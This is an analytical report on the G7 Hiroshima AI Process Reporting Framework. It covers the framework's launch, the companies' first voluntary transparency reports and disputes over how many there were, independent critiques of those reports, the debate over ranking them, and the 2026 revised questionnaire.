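The launch can fairly be described as being at the margin of the summit, since it happened before the leaders arrived and in a different building, and their statement did not mention it. Showing that somebody pushed it there would require evidence that its backers wanted a place in the leaders' programme and were refused one, and no such evidence has come to light. The framework received more support than many other projects. The French government co-hosted the launch, and three days later the summit gave an hour to a panel on which two of the framework's most senior backers, Plonk and Imagawa, could discuss it.

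There is even less evidence that the summit's change of emphasis shaped the framework. The G7 had agreed on the questionnaire in December 2024, and the questions follow a code from October 2023. Some questions, especially those on digital literacy and beneficial uses of AI, resemble the Paris agenda, but they come from the code, which the G7 wrote before France had set the summit's themes. The OECD's announcement of the event, *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), still used the G7's older vocabulary of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

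The summit may have had some influence on the drafting, because France belonged to the G7 and its working groups for the summit had been meeting since summer 2024. The summit more plausibly affected the launch date. The OECD had missed its target of late 2024, and a Friday just before the summit was a convenient time to find officials, companies and journalists in Paris.

The summit's effect on the companies' reports is harder to measure. Companies had until 15 April to write their first reports, and the leaders in Paris had given them little reason to make them detailed. The summit statement contained no request for participation, and the American government had just said that it worried more about regulation than about risk. Any pressure for full answers would have to come from the OECD, the Japanese government, or the companies' customers and critics.

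## Who reported by 15 April 2025, and what came of it?

The OECD invited AI developers in any jurisdiction that adheres to its 2019 AI Principles to file a first report by 15 April 2025, just under ten weeks after the launch. It also welcomed later reports and yearly updates. By the end of April it had published 19 reports, and 12 of the 13 pledging companies had kept their promise.

### Recruiting before the deadline

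In *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025*, the OECD told developers that they could "help establish the standard for responsible AI governance" and learn from their peers. It offered no more tangible benefit, such as an advantage in bidding for government contracts or relief from another reporting duty. It named eight companies that had already committed, including Amazon.

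At the Tokyo meeting of the Friends Group on 27 and 28 February, Japan launched a Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, partly to bring in more reports, according to the *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The community had 16 founding members. Twelve were companies that had already pledged to report (every pledging company except Anthropic), and the others were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA and the non-profit SaferAI.

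Oracle Japan and Palo Alto Networks had joined the community by July 2025, according to Teramura and Iida, but neither had filed a report by late November 2026. Hitachi and Infosys, which were members by March 2026, filed reports in late 2025, though it is unclear whether membership influenced their decision to file.

Business at OECD, the business lobby, issued its statement on 14 April, too late to recruit anyone for the first deadline. The lobby called the framework promising, stressed that companies could decide for themselves, and said the framework was "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". Several of the organisations that filed did not fit that description.

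### The first 19 reports

The OECD published the reports about two months before the June date given in its appeal. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes every pledging company except Amazon. Seven organisations that were not among the 13 pledging companies also filed reports. The sizes and page counts below come from an annex by Bogen and colleagues, who used the OECD's size classes, in which a micro enterprise has fewer than 10 employees, a medium one has 50 to 249 and a large one has at least 250.

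| Organisation | Country | Size | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Large | 12 |
| TELUS | Canada | Large | 23 |
| KYP.ai | Germany | Medium | 27 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | Medium | 14 |
| MGOIT | Romania | Micro | 22 |
| West Lake Research & Education Service | United States | Micro | 13 |
| Data Privacy and AI | Germany | Micro | 9 |

The OECD presented this variety as a sign of the framework's global reach. It does show that a very small organisation could complete the form. But Data Privacy and AI is a consultancy, and it used its report to outline how it advises clients. Such a report contains little information about how anyone builds a powerful model safely. A report's length doesn't indicate its importance either. The preparatory school's report was four pages longer than Anthropic's, and Microsoft's 60-page report was six times as long as Anthropic's.

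Exactly who met the deadline is unclear. In the OECD's public register, 14 of the 19 reports have publication dates of 15 April or earlier, and those of SoftBank, Google, KDDI, Fujitsu and Rakuten have dates between 16 and 23 April. These five companies may well have filed on time, however, because publication may have lagged behind filing. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 11 of the companies in order of submission, and KDDI, one of the five, comes first.

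Meta and Mistral AI, both members of the task force, still had no report in the register by late November 2026, which mattered more than a report arriving a few days late. Amazon filed on 31 October 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

### Why the counts differ

Later accounts give 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports for the first version of the questionnaire. Most of the differences arise because the counts were taken on different dates.

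| Total | Reached on | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | The first reports |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys |

The OECD used the first 20 reports for its September 2025 analysis, and Bogen and colleagues studied 24 for their January 2026 article. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, counted 25 in May 2026. In its *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP puts the number of first reports at 17 and dates them to 22 April. Its list leaves out MGOIT and West Lake.

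The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* wrongly says that the OECD's 2025 study analysed all 25 reports. The OECD published that study in September, before five of the 25 organisations had filed.

### What the OECD learned from the answers

The OECD had promised an analysis for June 2025. It held a workshop that month and released the full study, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), on 25 September. The study describes the practices that 20 organisations reported under each of the questionnaire's seven parts. It presents the results as "preliminary insights" and relies on the organisations' own unchecked answers.

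Larger technology firms reported more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and often informed clients through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). This is plausible, since large firms can afford specialist safety teams. But they can also afford people who write well about safety, so readers can't tell from the reports alone whether these firms assess risks better or just describe their assessments better.

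Developers of highly capable models said they added safeguards once a model's abilities passed a set threshold, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many organisations also described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A few were looking at security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

The results were weaker on AI-generated content. Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design, but watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar technical marks were rare outside some large firms. The code asks for such marks where technically feasible, so this was one of the few gaps the study pointed to between the code and common practice.

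The OECD also wrote that investment in AI safety was growing and that efforts to govern AI were expanding. The first round of reports is poor evidence for either trend because there was no earlier round to compare it with, and the OECD gave no growth figures in its summary.

Not everything in the reports can be attributed to the framework, either. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments already covered some of the same topics. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that companies stressed the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. Some of the practices in these voluntary reports may therefore result more from binding law than from the G7's code.

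### Why companies took part

In April and May 2025, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, and the interviews took about 30 to 45 minutes per company.

Their companies had written for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they followed international norms, and others hoped to win the trust of regulators or influence new laws. Companies that sell to other businesses often wrote for clients choosing a supplier. Some companies wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

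Many interviewees also valued the effect on their own staff, because answering the questions required a company to bring its technical, legal and management departments together and settle who was responsible for what. This is the best evidence that the questionnaire changed anything inside companies, though better coordination does not show that their models became safer. The effort varied greatly, with some companies mostly rearranging information they had already published and others having to collect new material. Several Japanese companies found it difficult to explain the exercise to the departments involved.

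All 11 companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed had pledged before the launch to report. They also asked the other eight organisations for interviews, including Anthropic and all seven that had filed without a pledge, but could not arrange any. Their findings therefore don't show why a preparatory school or a Romanian micro enterprise took part, or why Meta did not.

Interviewees also complained about the form. They were often unsure what a question was for, how much detail to give, and whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy. Companies that both build AI and use other firms' AI did not know which role to write from. Yet some respondents thought this looseness had let more kinds of organisation take part.

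### High-level answers, and the case against ranking

Bogen and colleagues wrote the most thorough independent criticism for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents are not a representative sample. About half of them knew of the framework but not in detail.

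Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The authors were friendly to the framework and wanted it to continue, which if anything makes their criticism of the reports more credible.

Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify", even the more detailed ones. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave the results, such as error rates, needed to judge whether the tests worked. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. A customer reading that a supplier "conducts red teaming" could not tell how often the testers succeeded or whether the programme had started.

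The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. TELUS Digital marked several parts as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages, and some used links instead of answers. A company can rewrite a linked page after filing, so a reader comparing its 2025 and 2026 practices may find only the 2026 version.

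Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, whose answers mattered most for severe risks, sometimes gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to their own documents.

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for scoring the reports and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo with officials, academics and most of their interviewees. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD later reported the participants' view that ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation".

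The objection has some force. Suppose one company reports that testers broke through its safeguards in a fifth of their attempts, while a rival writes only that it tests thoroughly. A crude score could put the rival ahead, and the first company would learn to leave the number out next time. Because the scheme is voluntary, it could also stop reporting.

But the first reports contained little candour for a ranking to endanger, and hardly anyone had published a number like that. Bogen and colleagues also mention that comparison could expose gaps between companies and their peers, which is a less noble reason for companies to dislike it. A good scoring system could reward disclosure by giving credit to a company that publishes its figure and none to a rival that doesn't.

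There are also ways to make reports more useful without ranking them. Bogen and colleagues proposed examples of good answers, some quantitative measures, filters for comparing similar organisations, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. Ema and colleagues accepted that checking matters but thought audits might work better in a separate scheme. That would keep it easy for organisations to take part, but readers would have to look elsewhere for proof of what the reports claim.

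CAIDP thought the problem was relying on voluntary promises at all. In June 2025 it called the first reports "a meaningful step" but urged the G7 to turn the principles behind the reports into enforceable law.

### Version 2.0

In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP. The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. TECH7, a group of trade associations, organised the launch event.

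The revision dealt with several complaints about the form. The OECD now distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also simplified the questionnaire's structure, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms, and linked it to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The revised questionnaire also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

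The OECD still does not verify what organisations submit. Its announcement of the new version did not mention the audit statements or quantitative measures that Bogen and colleagues had recommended four months earlier.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) still described the framework in October as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They credit version 2.0 with some improvement but say that it does not ask a company which risks it faces, or which of its measures addresses which risk. Their own research suggests that this matters because companies can be selective about which risks they mention. In public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, 85% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample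 leaves out several leading developers that are not listed on a stock exchange.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the day after its launch. By late November 2026 the register had 35 reports from that year, 31 of which the OECD had published together on 2 October. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had filed one of these reports, a much lower share than in the first round. Mistral AI, Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had pledged but not yet reported. Meta was not on the list of pledges.

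Sixteen of the 35 organisations had also filed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so readers can compare two sets of answers from some leading developers. The 19 newcomers included Cohere and OpenText, both from Canada. Ten of the newcomers were French, whereas the first 25 organisations included none from France. The French government may have recruited domestic organisations, as Japan's presumably had for the first round.
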